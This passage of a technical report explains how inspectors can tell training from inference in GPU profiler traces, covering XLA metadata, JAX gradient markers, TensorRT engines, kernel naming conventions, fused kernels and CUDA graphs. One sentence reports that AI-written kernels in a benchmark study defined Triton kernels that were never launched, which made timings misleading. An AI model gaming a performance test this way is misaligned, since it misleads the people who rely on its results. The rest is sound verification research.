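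The function's name is the most convenient evidence of the workload. XLA names a module after the function that the developer compiled, and OpenXLA's *Memory Viewer Tool* gives `jit_train_step` and `jit_generate` as typical examples. Most developers choose these names for their own convenience, so they are worth reading, but a name can be unintentionally misleading. One GitHub user compiled `jax.value_and_grad(net.apply)`, which computes gradients, and the resulting module was named `jit_apply`. JAX had kept the name of the inner function, `apply`, which is the usual name for running a model forward.

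An inspector with the HLO can also compare the module's inputs with its outputs. `train_step` takes two weight matrices and returns two of the same shapes, whereas `forward_only` returns only predictions. Language models need some care here, because their inference programs often take a cache of earlier tokens and return an updated copy. But a cache has different dimensions from a set of weights, and the HLO shows how the program uses each.

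### What the annotations preserve

XLA's metadata travels with the individual HLO instructions. Taking Toulme's block as the example, a profiler or an HLO file can provide the following:

| Annotation | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framework operation name | The path from the compiled function to the operation | `jit(mini_attention)/jit(main)/softmax/exp` |
| Source location | File and line of the Python code | `tpu.py`, line 49 |
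| HLO text | The instruction, with data types and shapes | an `exponential` on a 16 × 64 array |
| Body of the fusion | All the instructions that XLA merged | division, subtraction, exponential, division |

The operation name looks like a file path. It includes `softmax` because Toulme marked that function with a JAX labeling tool. By default, JAX doesn't keep the names of Python functions called inside a compiled function, but names that a developer adds survive compilation. When JAX's developers revised the system in 2025, they made sure to keep the outermost name, such as `jit(mini_attention)`.

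An inspector would need the body of each fusion as well as its label. In Toulme's final HLO, one fusion performs the last division of RMSNorm, then the subtraction, exponential and division of softmax. Its label covers only the last step, the softmax division on line 50. The RMSNorm division, on line 42, appears only in the body.

When a user points at a kernel, Nsight Systems shows the HLO instruction in a field called "HLO" and the body of the fusion in "Called HLO". XProf, Google's profiler for XLA programs, puts similar information in a table with one row per HLO operation. OpenXLA's *HLO Op Stats Tool* lists the table's columns, which include the framework operation name, the HLO text, the number of times the operation ran and the rate of arithmetic. XLA calculates the amount of arithmetic from the instructions, so XProf doesn't have to infer it from a kernel name, as TraceLens does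 for Inductor.

Another column marks *rematerialization*, which means recomputing an intermediate result instead of keeping it in memory. Training can need this because the backward pass uses results from the forward pass, and storing them for a large model can take more memory than the chip has. Inference can discard most intermediate results as soon as the next layer has used them. A trace with a lot of rematerialization is therefore probably from training, although XLA can also recompute results to fit any large program into memory. AMD's tool can filter JAX kernels by the words `remat` and `checkpoint` in their metadata, which would find many of these steps.

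NVIDIA's *nsys-jax wrapper for Nsight Systems* describes a command that collects most of this in one archive. The command runs the profiler and sets XLA to save its HLO. It then searches the HLO for references to Python files and copies those files into the archive, including the developer's program and the libraries it uses. An inspector would have to request such an archive, but could then use it to trace a kernel to its HLO and then to the source code. With older versions of XLA, the HLO could be missing if JAX had loaded an already compiled program from its cache, so `nsys-jax` used to turn the cache off.

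Developers can also save HLO without running a profiler. Once they set an output folder, XLA by default writes text files of each module before and after optimization. The optimized file contains the fusions, so it is the one to match with a trace.

### Gradient markers in a real HLO file

*Questions about XLA instruction metadata* (Kulshreshtha, 2022), a post to the XLA developers' mailing list, includes part of an optimized HLO file from TensorFlow 2.6. The excerpt contains a fusion with the unhelpful name `fused_computation.116`, which takes two 65,536 × 512 arrays. It keeps the values in the first array where the second is positive and replaces the rest with zero. It returns the resulting array and the sum of each of its columns.

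The labels make it clear that this is training, which the arithmetic alone wouldn't prove to a skeptic. The operation names begin with `Adam/gradients_1/gradients/dlrm`, which refers to Adam, a common optimizer, and DLRM, a type of recommendation model. The names for the comparison and selection end in `Relu_grad/ReluGrad`, and the name for the sum ends in `BiasAdd_grad/BiasAddGrad`. The fusion therefore computes the gradients of a ReLU and of a bias, in a layer that the labels also identify. XLA's optimization passes preserved all of these labels.

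Many instructions in the file lack a second field, `op_type`, which holds the bare name of the TensorFlow operation. Kulshreshtha found that it was already missing before optimization, so XLA's passes hadn't removed it. The labels on constants are less reliable than those on arithmetic. Two constants in the fusion have labels from unrelated parts of the model, probably because XLA keeps only one copy of identical constants.

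JAX marks gradients differently because it computes them by transforming functions. The first transformation, `jvp` (for Jacobian-vector product), calculates derivatives alongside the original function. The second, `transpose`, reverses that calculation so that it runs from the loss back to the weights. JAX's source code, in a copy hosted on Gemfury, adds `jvp` to operation names when it applies the first transformation. The name of a backward operation should contain `transpose(jvp(...))`, while forward operations in the same differentiated function should have only `jvp(...)`.

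This would be strong evidence of training. JAX adds the marker whatever the developer calls the function, and a plain forward pass shouldn't produce it. The marker also applies to matrix multiplications, so HLO operation names can distinguish forward from backward GEMMs, which library kernel names usually can't. Even a short sample from the forward pass might be enough, since `jvp` in the names would show that the program is computing derivatives.

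Some programs compute derivatives without training. Models of molecules, for example, often predict an energy and differentiate it to get the forces on each atom. An inspector would rule out such cases by looking for the weight update. In `train_step` the update comes after `jax.value_and_grad`, so it has no gradient marker and appears as an ordinary multiplication and subtraction. The HLO would show the gradients going into that subtraction and the new weights coming out of the module.

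Developers can attach their own tags, but these aren't a substitute for JAX's markers. JAX's *Attaching XLA Metadata with set_xla_metadata* explains that a tag on a block of code applies to both its forward and backward operations.

### Where the annotations run out

OpenXLA describes the relation between HLO operations and GPU kernels as N:M, meaning one kernel can carry out many operations and one operation can need several kernels. A fused kernel has only one start and end time, so the trace can't show how long each operation inside it took, even when the annotations list those operations.

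Source locations can be incomplete because JAX by default records at most ten levels of the chain of Python calls that led to an operation. Model libraries often nest function calls deeply, so all ten levels may belong to the library and leave out the developer's own code. NVIDIA advises developers with such programs to remove the limit, and `nsys-jax` does so automatically. Operation names are separate from the call chain, so gradient markers remain even when the chain is cut short. A bigger problem is that Nsight Systems loses some of the annotations for kernels inside CUDA graphs.

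Custom calls hide the operations inside them. This hardly matters for a call to cuBLAS, since the library is known to multiply matrices and the HLO gives their shapes. For convolutions, the call type can also show the phase of training. An old version of XLA's source code has separate call types for the forward pass, the gradient of the input and the gradient of the filter (a convolution's weights).

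Kernels that developers write themselves are harder to interpret. Developers may write them in Pallas, JAX's language for custom kernels, and XLA treats the result as a custom call. Until recently, XProf showed such a call as one opaque block. Google's *Unlocking TPU performance* (June 2026) introduced two settings that make XProf display the code inside the call in MLIR, an intermediate language. The announcement covers only TPUs, so inspectors can't count on the same view for GPUs.

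Developers have to turn on those settings when they compile the program. AWS's *Capture and View Profiles in Neuron Explorer* similarly tells developers using the company's own AI chips to set two debugging options before compiling if they want more descriptive layer names. As with Inductor's kernel names, adding the labels later means recompiling.

Custom calls also make XProf's estimates of arithmetic less reliable. Google warns that figures from XLA's cost model can be badly skewed, or not work at all, for custom kernels. Teams often write custom kernels for attention, which can account for a substantial share of a language model's arithmetic on long texts. An inspector checking a training run against a FLOP limit would have to calculate that arithmetic separately, using the shapes of each call's input and output arrays.

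## TensorRT and other compilers built for inference

`torch.compile` and XLA can compile training steps as well as forward passes, so an inspector has to search their kernels for signs of training. TensorRT, NVIDIA's inference compiler, only does inference. According to NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works*, it turns a trained model into a fast program for a specific GPU. TensorRT kernels in a trace are therefore almost certainly doing inference, but that inference could be part of a training run.

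### From a trained model to an engine

A developer usually starts by exporting the model to ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a file format that the main frameworks can write. The file contains the weights and a graph of operators, which ONNX calls nodes. ViT-Large, the image-recognition model used as the example in NVIDIA's *Performance Benchmarking*, has 2,577 nodes. TensorRT parses the file, and its *builder* compiles the result into an *engine*.

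The builder first simplifies the graph by removing calculations that don't affect the output, computing constants in advance and fusing layers. In TensorRT, a *layer* is an operator or a fused group of operators. Many of the fusions listed in NVIDIA's *Layer Fusion Catalog* resemble Inductor's. For example, TensorRT can fuse a convolution with the ReLU that follows it, or combine a chain of elementwise steps into one kernel.

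Another type of fusion removes a step completely. If a convolution's output goes through a fixed rescaling, the builder can apply the rescaling to the convolution's weights once, before the model runs. NVIDIA gives batch normalization as an example of a step that TensorRT merges this way. The merge only works when the weights and the normalization statistics are both fixed, as they are in inference. So if an inspector knows that a model uses batch normalization and finds no kernel computing batch statistics, that is fairly good evidence of inference, even if the kernel names are meaningless.

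For each layer, the builder then times candidate *tactics* on the GPU and keeps the fastest. A tactic is a particular kernel with settings such as its tile size. By default, the builder runs each candidate at least four times and averages the results, according to NVIDIA's *Optimizing TensorRT Performance*. Because the choice depends on these timings, two builds of the same model may contain different kernels, as with Inductor's max-autotune search.

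Building can take tens of minutes for a large model. NVIDIA advises developers not to profile this phase, because the trace would include every candidate kernel.

The builder saves the engine as a file, also called a *plan*. The file contains the optimized graph, the compiled kernels and almost all of the weights. By default, it works only with the TensorRT version and GPU model that produced it. To run the model, an application loads the file and calls `enqueueV3()` for each batch. As with Inductor's fused kernels, the CPU side of the trace has no `aten::` entries for the operators inside the engine.

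### How TensorRT names fused layers

Inductor's kernel names list types of operators. TensorRT's layer names are often built from the names of individual nodes in the developer's model, which can be more useful because they show where in the model a calculation belongs. Here are some examples from NVIDIA's documentation and user forum, with the long paths cut down:

| Layer name | What it covers |
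|---|---|
| `ip1 + relu1` | A matrix multiplication named `ip1` and a ReLU named `relu1` |
| `fusedPointwiseNode(add1, relu1)` | An elementwise addition and a ReLU |
| `…layer.21…query/MatMul+…value/MatMul+…key/MatMul_myl0_152` | Three matrix multiplications in one attention block |
| `_gemm_mha_v2_myl0_153` | The attention calculation that follows them |
| `{ForeignNode[/model/Reshape_29 + /model/Reshape_30 + /model/Transpose_10.../model/Cast_26]}` | A region of unstated size |

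The `myl` in two of these names refers to Myelin, a compiler inside TensorRT that optimizes whole regions of a graph together. TensorRT 8 grouped such a region under the name `ForeignNode`. The `ForeignNode` example, from an error log in the NVIDIA forum post *Failed to convert model using tensorrt 8.5.3*, lists three nodes, an ellipsis and the last node, so a reader can't tell how many operators the region contains. The layers in NVIDIA's current examples are much smaller, but their names can still leave out a lot.

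The two attention layers in the table come from ViT-Large and run one after the other. An attention block starts by multiplying its input by three weight matrices to get queries, keys and values. TensorRT does all three multiplications in one GEMM, and the combined name identifies them as part of layer 21. The next name contains only `gemm` and `mha`, for multi-head attention, so it doesn't show which of ViT-Large's 24 attention blocks it belongs to, although its number directly follows that of the GEMM.

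An engine built with full detail also has a metadata field listing the ONNX nodes that went into each layer. For the fused attention layer, the field lists two matrix multiplications, a softmax and six conversions to or from a smaller number format, all with `layer.21` in their paths.

The metadata field can be empty when developers skip the ONNX file and compile from PyTorch with Torch-TensorRT, as it is for a fused attention layer in NVIDIA's example. The conversion log does include PyTorch names, such as `vit.encoder.layer.23.intermediate`, but only if the developer turned on detailed logging and kept the output.

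These are all layer names, and a layer can launch several kernels. TensorRT puts an NVTX range around each layer on the CPU side so that a profiler can match kernels to layers. Without those ranges, an inspector has only the kernel names, which tend to resemble the tactic names. The tactic for the joint GEMM begins `sm89_xmma_gemm_e4m3e4m3`, where `e4m3` is an 8-bit floating-point format, and is about as easy to decode as a CUTLASS name. The attention tactic is `_gemm_mha_v2_` followed by a 32-digit hexadecimal code.

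TensorRT also has a built-in profiler that reports the time for each layer, but it can't separate the layers inside a loop, and it doesn't yet support some regions of transformer-like models. For these, NVIDIA recommends Nsight Systems, which shows the individual kernels, with TensorRT's layer labels in a row called `myelin-exec`.

### The profiling-verbosity setting

The `ProfilingVerbosity` setting, which the developer chooses before building an engine, determines how much of this information the engine contains. The setting controls both the NVTX labels and the output of the *engine inspector*, a TensorRT tool that lists an engine's layers.

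| Level | Engine inspector | NVTX labels |
|---|---|---|
| `NONE` | No layer information | Off |
| `LAYER_NAMES_ONLY` (default) | Layer names | Layer names |
| `DETAILED` | Names, layer types, array shapes, data types, tactics and source nodes | Names plus shapes, parameters and tactics |

NVIDIA's *Engine Tools and Debugging* shows the same layer at two of these levels. With the default setting, the inspector prints only `__mye15868_conv_act_pool_myl0_2`, from which a reader could guess that the layer combines a convolution, an activation function and a pooling step. With `DETAILED`, the inspector also shows that the input is one 224 × 224 color image and that the layer has 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels. The metadata confirms that the activation is a ReLU and the pooling is max pooling. These details match the opening layer of ResNet, a family of image-recognition networks.

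Shapes also make it possible to calculate the arithmetic without relying on names. The joint GEMM in ViT-Large multiplies a 25,216 × 1,024 array (128 images with 197 positions each) by three 1,024 × 1,024 matrices:

2 × 25,216 × 1,024 × 3,072 ≈ 159 billion operations

If the developer built the engine to accept inputs of varying size, the inspector prints −1 for each variable dimension. The real sizes have to come from the running program.

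Detail left out at build time can't be read from the engine later. Many engines will lack it because developers have little reason to change the default, and NVIDIA warns that detailed NVTX labels slow down the `enqueueV3()` call. An engine built with `NONE` must still expose the shapes and data types of its inputs and outputs so that applications can use it. For ViT-Large, the inputs are images and the output is 1,000 numbers per image, which strongly suggests a classifier but reveals almost nothing about the layers in between.

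The developer can rebuild the engine from the original model with `DETAILED` turned on. The builder would time the tactics again, so the new engine might contain different kernels from the ones in the trace. A *timing cache* from the first build avoids this problem by storing the measured times. NVIDIA recommends it to developers who want the same tactics in every build. The cache is valid only for the same type of GPU, the same software versions and matching builder settings, so an inspector would also want a record of those.

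Inspectors should be careful about opening engine files on their own computers. TensorRT's engine inspector works on a loaded engine, and NVIDIA equates loading an untrusted engine with running untrusted code on both the GPU and the host. The file format has no sandbox. An inspector could use an isolated machine, or ask the developer to export the layer information as a text file and watch them do it.

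Chu and Li describe TensorRT and ONNX Runtime as black boxes whose interfaces outsiders can't extend with attribution data. This is a fair complaint about adding new data, but a `DETAILED` engine built from ONNX already includes much of the attribution an inspector would want. However, the developer has to request it before the build.

### AOTInductor and ONNX Runtime

AOTInductor is a version of Inductor that compiles an exported model ahead of time, rather than when it first runs, into a package that a C++ program can load without Python. It is mainly used to serve finished models. Its Triton kernels generally follow Inductor's naming rule, so their names are easier to read than most of TensorRT's. But a `triton_poi_fused_mul_silu_0` kernel could come from either version of Inductor, so an inspector would need the CPU side of the trace or the package itself to tell that AOTInductor produced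 it.

Microsoft's ONNX Runtime runs ONNX models on many kinds of hardware. On NVIDIA GPUs it can run the nodes with its own kernels and vendor libraries, or hand parts of the graph to TensorRT. It also fuses common patterns into larger nodes with descriptive names, such as `SkipLayerNormalization` for an addition followed by layer normalization. Its profiler records times by node, which makes attribution fairly simple. Some versions of ONNX Runtime can also build backward passes and train models, so finding it in a trace is weaker evidence of inference than finding a TensorRT engine.

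### Engines inside a training run

TensorRT doesn't build a backward pass or an optimizer step, so if a trace shows that a kernel belongs to a TensorRT engine, an inspector can be fairly confident that it was part of a forward pass. This applies only to the engine's own kernels, because the same GPU could run a training program before or after the engine, or at the same time in another stream.

The engine's output can also go straight into training. In *distillation*, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. The larger model only needs to run forward, so a team could reasonably compile it with TensorRT. The trace would then contain an inference engine and, on the same chip or another, the smaller model's backward pass.

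Reinforcement learning is the more important case, because AI companies use it heavily to train language models. The model writes answers to a set of problems, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, then repeats the cycle with the new weights. Writing the answers is ordinary text generation, so developers use inference software for it, often vLLM or SGLang for large language models. TensorRT supports the same pattern, because a developer can build an engine that accepts new weights without a rebuild. NVIDIA calls this *refitting*, and its *TensorRT’s Capabilities* gives reinforcement learning as an example use.

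Generation accounts for about 25 percent of the GEMM arithmetic if the training program uses each generated token once. The model's weight matrices process each token once during generation and once in the forward pass of training, and the backward pass needs two GEMMs for each forward one, so generation is one of four roughly equal shares. Discarding some of the answers raises that share, and training on the same answers several times lowers it.

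Generation usually takes a larger share of the time. A model generates text one token at a time, so the chip must read the weights from memory again for each new token. Training can process all the tokens of a finished answer together, which uses the arithmetic units much more efficiently. If an operation takes *s* times as long in generation as in training, and the same chips do both in turn, generation takes up *s* / (*s* + 3) of the combined time. That is 50 percent when *s* is 3 and 77 percent when *s* is 10, before counting any time chips spend waiting for the longest answers.

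A short trace from such a run could easily contain only inference. A longer one would include a backward pass if the same chips handled both generation and training. But many teams use separate chips for the two so that neither has to wait for the other. The generating chips then never run a backward pass, and even a complete trace of their work could look much like a trace from chips serving a commercial chatbot. If the rules count the arithmetic used to generate samples toward a training run's total, an inspector who decided those chips weren't part of a training run would leave out about a quarter of that total.

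The weights are a better clue than the kernels here. A company serving a finished model normally loads the weights once and keeps them until it releases a new version. In reinforcement learning, the chips generating outputs receive new weights after every training step or every few steps. These updates may appear in the trace as large memory copies or network transfers that recur throughout the run. Companies also use refitting to update their products, so a refittable engine isn't suspicious in itself. But an engine that receives a full set of new weights many times a day is much harder to explain as ordinary inference, and an inspector would want to know which chips the weights came from.

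## Hand-written and library kernels

Graph compilers leave most matrix multiplications, and so most of a large model's arithmetic, to kernels that people wrote in advance. The kernel's author or the team behind the library chooses each kernel's name, so the name doesn't come from a compiler rule.

### Where the names come from

A Triton kernel is a Python function, and by default the function's name becomes the kernel's name in the trace. Triton's *Persistent Matmul* tutorial performs the same multiplication with several kernels and profiles each one. Every run takes 2 × 8,192 × 8,192 × 512 operations, or about 69 billion.

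| Version | Kernel name | Time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Triton kernel | `matmul_kernel` | 0.413 ms |
| Triton kernel whose thread blocks each loop over several tiles | `matmul_kernel_persistent` | 0.432 ms |
| NVIDIA's cuBLAS library | `ampere_fp16_s16816gemm_fp16_128x128_ldg8_f2f_stages_32x5_tn` | 0.390 ms |

The two Triton names are clear because the tutorial's developer chose clear ones. The profile also shows the matrix sizes beside them because the developer wrote extra code to report them. Red Hat's *Triton kernel profiling with Proton and ROCm on AMD GPUs* (2026) explains that developers must write a launch-metadata function for Proton, Triton's profiler, to collect data from a kernel's inputs. Other profilers wouldn't show the sizes, because they are a label in Proton's report and not part of the compiled kernel's name. Triton's optional `repr` setting lets a developer replace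 the function's name with another.

CUDA C++, NVIDIA's lower-level language for kernels, can put more information in the name. Engineers often write a kernel as a *template*, with blanks for things like the number format or tile size. The compiler produces a separate kernel for each way of filling in the blanks and includes the filled-in values in its name. Quangnguyengiabku, in *Large standard deviation when profile cutlass profiler with nsys profiler*, was confused to find this one in a trace:

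`void cutlass::Kernel<cutlass_80_simt_sgemm_256x128_8x4_nn_align1>(T1::Params)`

The function is named only `Kernel`. All the useful information is in the template parameter between the angle brackets, so a tool that shortened the name to the function alone would lose it.

Vendor libraries contain so many kernel variants that their developers generate the names with code. A function in AMD's *fmha_fwd_kernel.hpp*, part of a library of attention kernels, uses the kernel's settings to build names that begin with `fmha_fwd_d`. A comment in the function reminds developers to keep it in sync with a separate script.

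### Two names, part by part

The GPT-2 trace that Chu and Li recorded includes a GEMM kernel, `cutlass_80_simt_sgemm_128x32_tn`, and an attention kernel, `fmha_cutlassF_f32`.

The `80` in the GEMM name stands for Ampere, the 2020 chip generation that NVIDIA's engineers designed the kernel for. Later chips can run it too, so the number doesn't identify the card used, which in Chu and Li's case was a much newer Blackwell.

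According to NVIDIA's *CUTLASS Profiler*, the `t` in the final `tn` stands for a matrix stored row by row and the `n` for one stored column by column. These letters can hint at the phase of training, because a linear layer's three training GEMMs use the stored matrices in different orientations. With PyTorch's usual way of storing weights, the kernel name ends in `tn` for the forward pass, `nn` for the input gradient and `nt` for the weight gradient. A trace with many `nt` GEMMs is therefore probably from training. The endings are not conclusive, because some models store their weights the other way around, and some 8-bit kernels accept only one layout, so the software has to rearrange the data first.

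The GEMM kernel's name doesn't include the size of the matrices. One of NVIDIA's examples runs the same kernel with inner dimensions from 8 to 4,096, and the largest multiplication takes 512 times as much arithmetic as the smallest.

Chu and Li give the attention kernel's name in a shortened form. Supermodel Tools' *FwdKernel Class* reproduces the PyTorch code that builds the full version. GPT-2's attention heads work with vectors of 64 numbers, and for a head of that size on an Ampere chip the code gives `fmha_cutlassF_f32_aligned_64x64_rf_sm80`:

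| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `fmha` | Fused multi-head attention |
| `cutlass` | Built with NVIDIA's CUTLASS library |
| `F` | Forward pass |
| `f32` | 32-bit floating-point numbers |
| `aligned` | The inputs start at memory addresses that allow faster reads |
| `64x64` | The kernel handles 64 queries and 64 keys at a time |
| `rf` | The running output stays in registers (`gmem` would mean the GPU's main memory) |
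| `sm80` | Designed for Ampere |

Every part of both names follows a convention that isn't guaranteed to hold. NVIDIA changed its convention with CUTLASS 3.0, which produces names like `cutlass3x_sm90_tensorop_gemm_f16_f16_f32_f16_f32_128x128x64_2x1x1_0_ntn_align8`. NVIDIA's guide to the new names explains two parts, `s` and `64x128x16`, that don't appear in its example.

Even the word `cutlass` doesn't prove that a kernel uses CUTLASS. maknee's *Maybe consider putting "cutlass" in your CUDA/Triton kernels* shows that NVIDIA's compiler optimizes a kernel differently if its name contains that word. maknee wrote the post in response to reports that renaming a Triton kernel had sped it up by 100 trillion operations per second or more. maknee's own results were mixed. One CUTLASS example ran 20 percent slower without the special treatment, FlashAttention 2 slowed by at most 1 percent, and Triton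 kernels on an older card generally didn't change. Still, an engineer could reasonably put `cutlass` in the name of an unrelated kernel to try to speed it up.

### Forward and backward kernels

The names of well-known public kernels often show which phase they belong to. The most important example is *FlashAttention*, a widely used method for computing attention. Attention compares every token in a text with every other token, so the table of scores grows with the square of the text's length. FlashAttention computes this table in small blocks in the chip's fast memory and never writes out the full table.

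The backward pass needs its own kernels because it can't start until the gradient of the attention output is available. In NVIDIA's *SDPA Backward (SM100, D=256)*, for example, two kernels take that gradient and the results of the forward pass, and return gradients for the queries, keys and values. Developers usually give the kernels for the two passes different names:

| Software | Forward | Backward |
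|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | `flash_fwd…` | `flash_bwd…` |
| PyTorch's CUTLASS attention | `fmha_cutlassF…` | `fmha_cutlassB…` |
| CUTLASS convolutions | `…fprop…` | `…dgrad…` or `…wgrad…` |

FlashAttention's source files follow the same pattern. GitLink's *Update the flash attn kernels* lists files such as `flash_fwd_hdim128_fp16_sm80.cu`, whose name also gives the size of the attention heads and the number format.

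A backward attention kernel is strong evidence that the program computes gradients, and its name can also reveal something about the model. The code in Supermodel Tools' *BwdKernel Class* includes special kernels for the backward pass of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with attention heads of size 80. Under PyTorch's naming formula, one of them is called `fmha_cutlassB_f16_aligned_128x64_k96_sm80`. An inspector who saw this name would know the approximate head size and that the program was running a backward pass, though other models with similar heads could use the same kernel.

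Some public code is less informative. The kernel in NVIDIA's FlashAttention tutorial for its newer cuTile language is named just `fmha_kernel`. A descriptive name in the source code may also be missing from the trace. In EasyDeL, a JAX library, the Triton function `_attn_bwd_dkdv` computes the gradients of the keys and values. It is a helper inside a larger kernel, and a trace shows only the larger kernel's name.

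A company's private kernels can be even harder to identify, because their developers might name them after an internal project or a version number that only colleagues need to understand. Closed libraries cause a similar problem. Chu and Li couldn't link more than 85 percent of the kernel time in one cuDNN-based workload to PyTorch operators.

### Optimizations that merge the phases

Some ordinary optimizations save memory by moving work between the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer step, so an inspector may not see these phases run one after another in a training step.

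Liger Kernel is LinkedIn's open-source collection of Triton kernels for training language models. *Liger Kernel* (Hsu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 20 percent more training throughput and 60 percent less memory use than Hugging Face's implementations. Several popular training tools let developers turn Liger on with a single setting, so inspectors are likely to come across it.

The optimization concerns a language model's last layer, which multiplies each token's internal representation by a large matrix to produce one score, or *logit*, for every word piece in the vocabulary. Google's Gemma has a vocabulary of about 256,000, so a batch of 8 texts with 4,096 tokens each produces 16.8 gigabytes of logits. Their gradient would need the same amount of memory again.

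Liger avoids storing either array in full. The usual training loss is *cross-entropy*, which penalizes the model for giving the correct word piece a low probability. Its gradient with respect to one token's logits is

y − t

where y is the list of probabilities the model assigned and t has a 1 for the correct word piece and a 0 for all the others. The forward pass needs y to compute the loss anyway, so Liger computes the gradient at the same time and writes it over the logits.

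*Fused linear cross-entropy* extends this to the last layer's matrix multiplication. Liger divides the tokens into chunks and does the following for each chunk:

1. One GEMM computes the logits.
2. A cross-entropy kernel computes the loss and replaces the logits with their gradient.
3. Two more GEMMs compute gradients for the layer's input and its weights.

In the Gemma example, Liger's rule for choosing the chunk size gives 64 chunks of 512 tokens, which take 192 GEMMs. All of them run inside the forward function, although 128 compute gradients. An inspector who assumed that the gradient calculations start at the first backward label would miscount those 128 as forward work.

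This wouldn't affect an estimate of the total arithmetic, but it would distort a comparison between the phases. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, the last layer has about 7 percent of the weights used in GEMMs. Counting its gradients as forward work would lower the ratio of backward to forward arithmetic in those GEMMs from 2 to about 1.6.

Most evidence of training is unaffected. The earlier layers can't compute their gradients until the loss is known, so they still have a normal backward pass, and the optimizer step still follows. The chunked loop is also a sign of training because it contains gradient GEMMs, which inference doesn't require.

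There is less evidence of training when developers train only a small part of a model. Hsu and colleagues also tested Liger with Medusa, a method that adds extra output heads to a language model so that it can predict several tokens at once. The first stage of Medusa training changes only the new heads, so a trace would show a forward pass through the entire model with no matching backward pass. Liger would compute many of the heads' gradients within the forward function, leaving only a short backward pass through the rest of the new heads, followed by an optimizer step. If the sample missed both, an inspector could easily mistake the run for inference.

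Another optimization removes the separate optimizer step. Normally, the program stores the gradient of every weight until the backward pass finishes, which takes 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights in a 16-bit format. But PyTorch lets developers attach a function that runs as soon as the gradient for an array of weights is ready. The function can update those weights and free the gradient's memory.

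The trace then has small update kernels scattered among the GEMMs of the backward pass, instead of a block of optimizer kernels at the end of each iteration. XLA can also produce this pattern when it compiles a whole training step. The backward pass is still fully visible and the update kernels still run in every iteration, but an inspector who looked only at the end of the iteration might conclude that the program computed gradients for some purpose other than training. If the attached function calls a standard PyTorch optimizer, the `Optimizer.step` label also appears, once for each array of weights.

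Many large training runs can't easily use this method because they use *gradient clipping*, which limits the overall size of the gradient before each update. Calculating that size requires all the gradients.

### Why engineers still fuse kernels by hand

Compilers can't yet match hand-written kernels for some kinds of fusion. In *Tile-Level Activation Overlap for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), Jangda, Sorensen and colleagues studied the first stage of the SwiGLU block on an H100. Without fusion, the activation and its memory traffic took between 9 and 37 percent of the time, with the highest shares in small models.

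Jangda and colleagues wrote two kernels that each do the whole stage in one launch. One computes a tile of the gate projection, applies SiLU while the result is still in registers, computes the matching tile of the up projection and writes out only the product. The other interleaves the columns of the two weight matrices into one matrix of twice the width, so each gate value comes out next to the up value it multiplies.

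`torch.compile` couldn't produce this fusion because it couldn't merge two GEMMs with different weights. Even with max-autotune on, its compiled code ran at only 34 to 94 percent of eager-mode speed, and extra compiler hints changed that speed by less than 4 percent. Jangda and colleagues report that their kernels were 3 to 7 times faster than the best compiled version at small batch sizes. For the smallest batch, the speedup calculated from their tables is between 3.7 and 5.6 times.

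The benefit nearly disappears for large models and batches. The better kernel was 2.47 times as fast as eager PyTorch for a half-billion-parameter model at the smallest batch size, but 1 percent slower for a 72-billion-parameter model at the largest. Since large training runs normally use large batches, inspectors should expect this fusion mainly in inference. The tests covered only one part of the model, on one type of chip.

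The result also does not apply to every compiler, since TensorRT's joint GEMM for queries, keys and values merges different weights too. This case is easier because the kernel can write out the three results without combining them first.

Compilers have also fallen behind hand-written kernels in attention. PyTorch's FlexAttention generates attention kernels through Triton, but the fastest kernels for Blackwell chips use techniques that its Triton version can't express. According to PyTorch's *FlexAttention FlashAttention-4 Fast and Flexible*, a small performance gap between FlexAttention and NVIDIA's hand-tuned cuDNN has grown into a "chasm".

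A fused GEMM with an unfamiliar name is a much bigger problem for an inspector than a fused elementwise kernel, because elementwise kernels do hardly any of the arithmetic. A kernel like those of Jangda and colleagues does two of the feed-forward block's three GEMMs, so an inspector who counted only GEMMs with recognizable names would miss two-thirds of the block's arithmetic. A kernel that ran a whole model would hide even more.

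### Kernels written by AI models

Writing a fast kernel used to take rare expertise, which limited how many new ones appeared. AI models can now do much of this work. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter model to write Triton kernels and tested it on KernelBench, which asks for faster versions of PyTorch code. On the benchmark's second level, 31.6 percent of the model's kernels were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as the original, compared with 28.6 percent for GPT-5. Taking the best version from several rounds of revision raised the model's score to 47.8 percent. The leading models have improved a great deal since GPT-5.

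A team can now have an AI model write a new kernel for each model, chip or batch size, and the AI model can give it any name. An inspector's list of known kernel names would therefore go out of date quickly, and a list of kernel hashes (digital fingerprints of the compiled code) even faster. A complete list isn't practical even for a single library, since NVIDIA says there are millions of possible CUTLASS kernels for its Hopper chips. Rules for decoding names cover more kernels than a list, but they work only for kernels whose developers follow a known naming convention.

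AI-written source code can also be a poor guide to what a program runs. Liu and colleagues found programs that defined a Triton kernel but never launched it, which made the timings misleading. Their test system now records which kernels run and rejects any program that launches no Triton kernel. Inspectors who receive source code have the same reason to check it against a trace.

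## CUDA graphs and megakernels

A kernel with a meaningless name still has its own line in the trace, and the kernels around it give some idea of what it does. CUDA graphs can hide those lines, and megakernels remove them.

### Capturing and replaying a CUDA graph

Launching a kernel takes a few microseconds, which is significant overhead if the kernel itself doesn't run for much longer. Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, needs 293 launches for every token it generates. *MPK* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured 3.8 microseconds per launch in eager mode on NVIDIA's B200 chip, or 1.1 milliseconds per token. CUDA graphs reduced this to 0.8 microseconds per launch, or 0.2 milliseconds per token.

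To make a graph, a program starts a capture and runs its normal code once. CUDA records the launches and their dependencies instead of executing them. The program can then replay the recording any number of times. Developers can write this themselves, or `torch.compile` can do it for them in its `reduce-overhead` mode.

The recording fixes each kernel's launch dimensions and the memory addresses it uses, so the program has to put new inputs at those addresses before each replay. If an array changes size, the program normally needs another graph. Inference servers therefore often record one graph for each of several batch sizes.

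Training programs can also use graphs. *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes a training framework, developed with AI, that captures the forward pass, loss and backward pass of a microbatch (the part of a batch that the chip processes at one time) as a single graph. Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training framework, builds a separate graph for each layer. ForgeTrain also combines gradient clipping, the Adam update and the conversion of the new weights to 16 bits in one Triton kernel, while Megatron-LM goes over all the weights three times.

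### One line per graph or one per kernel

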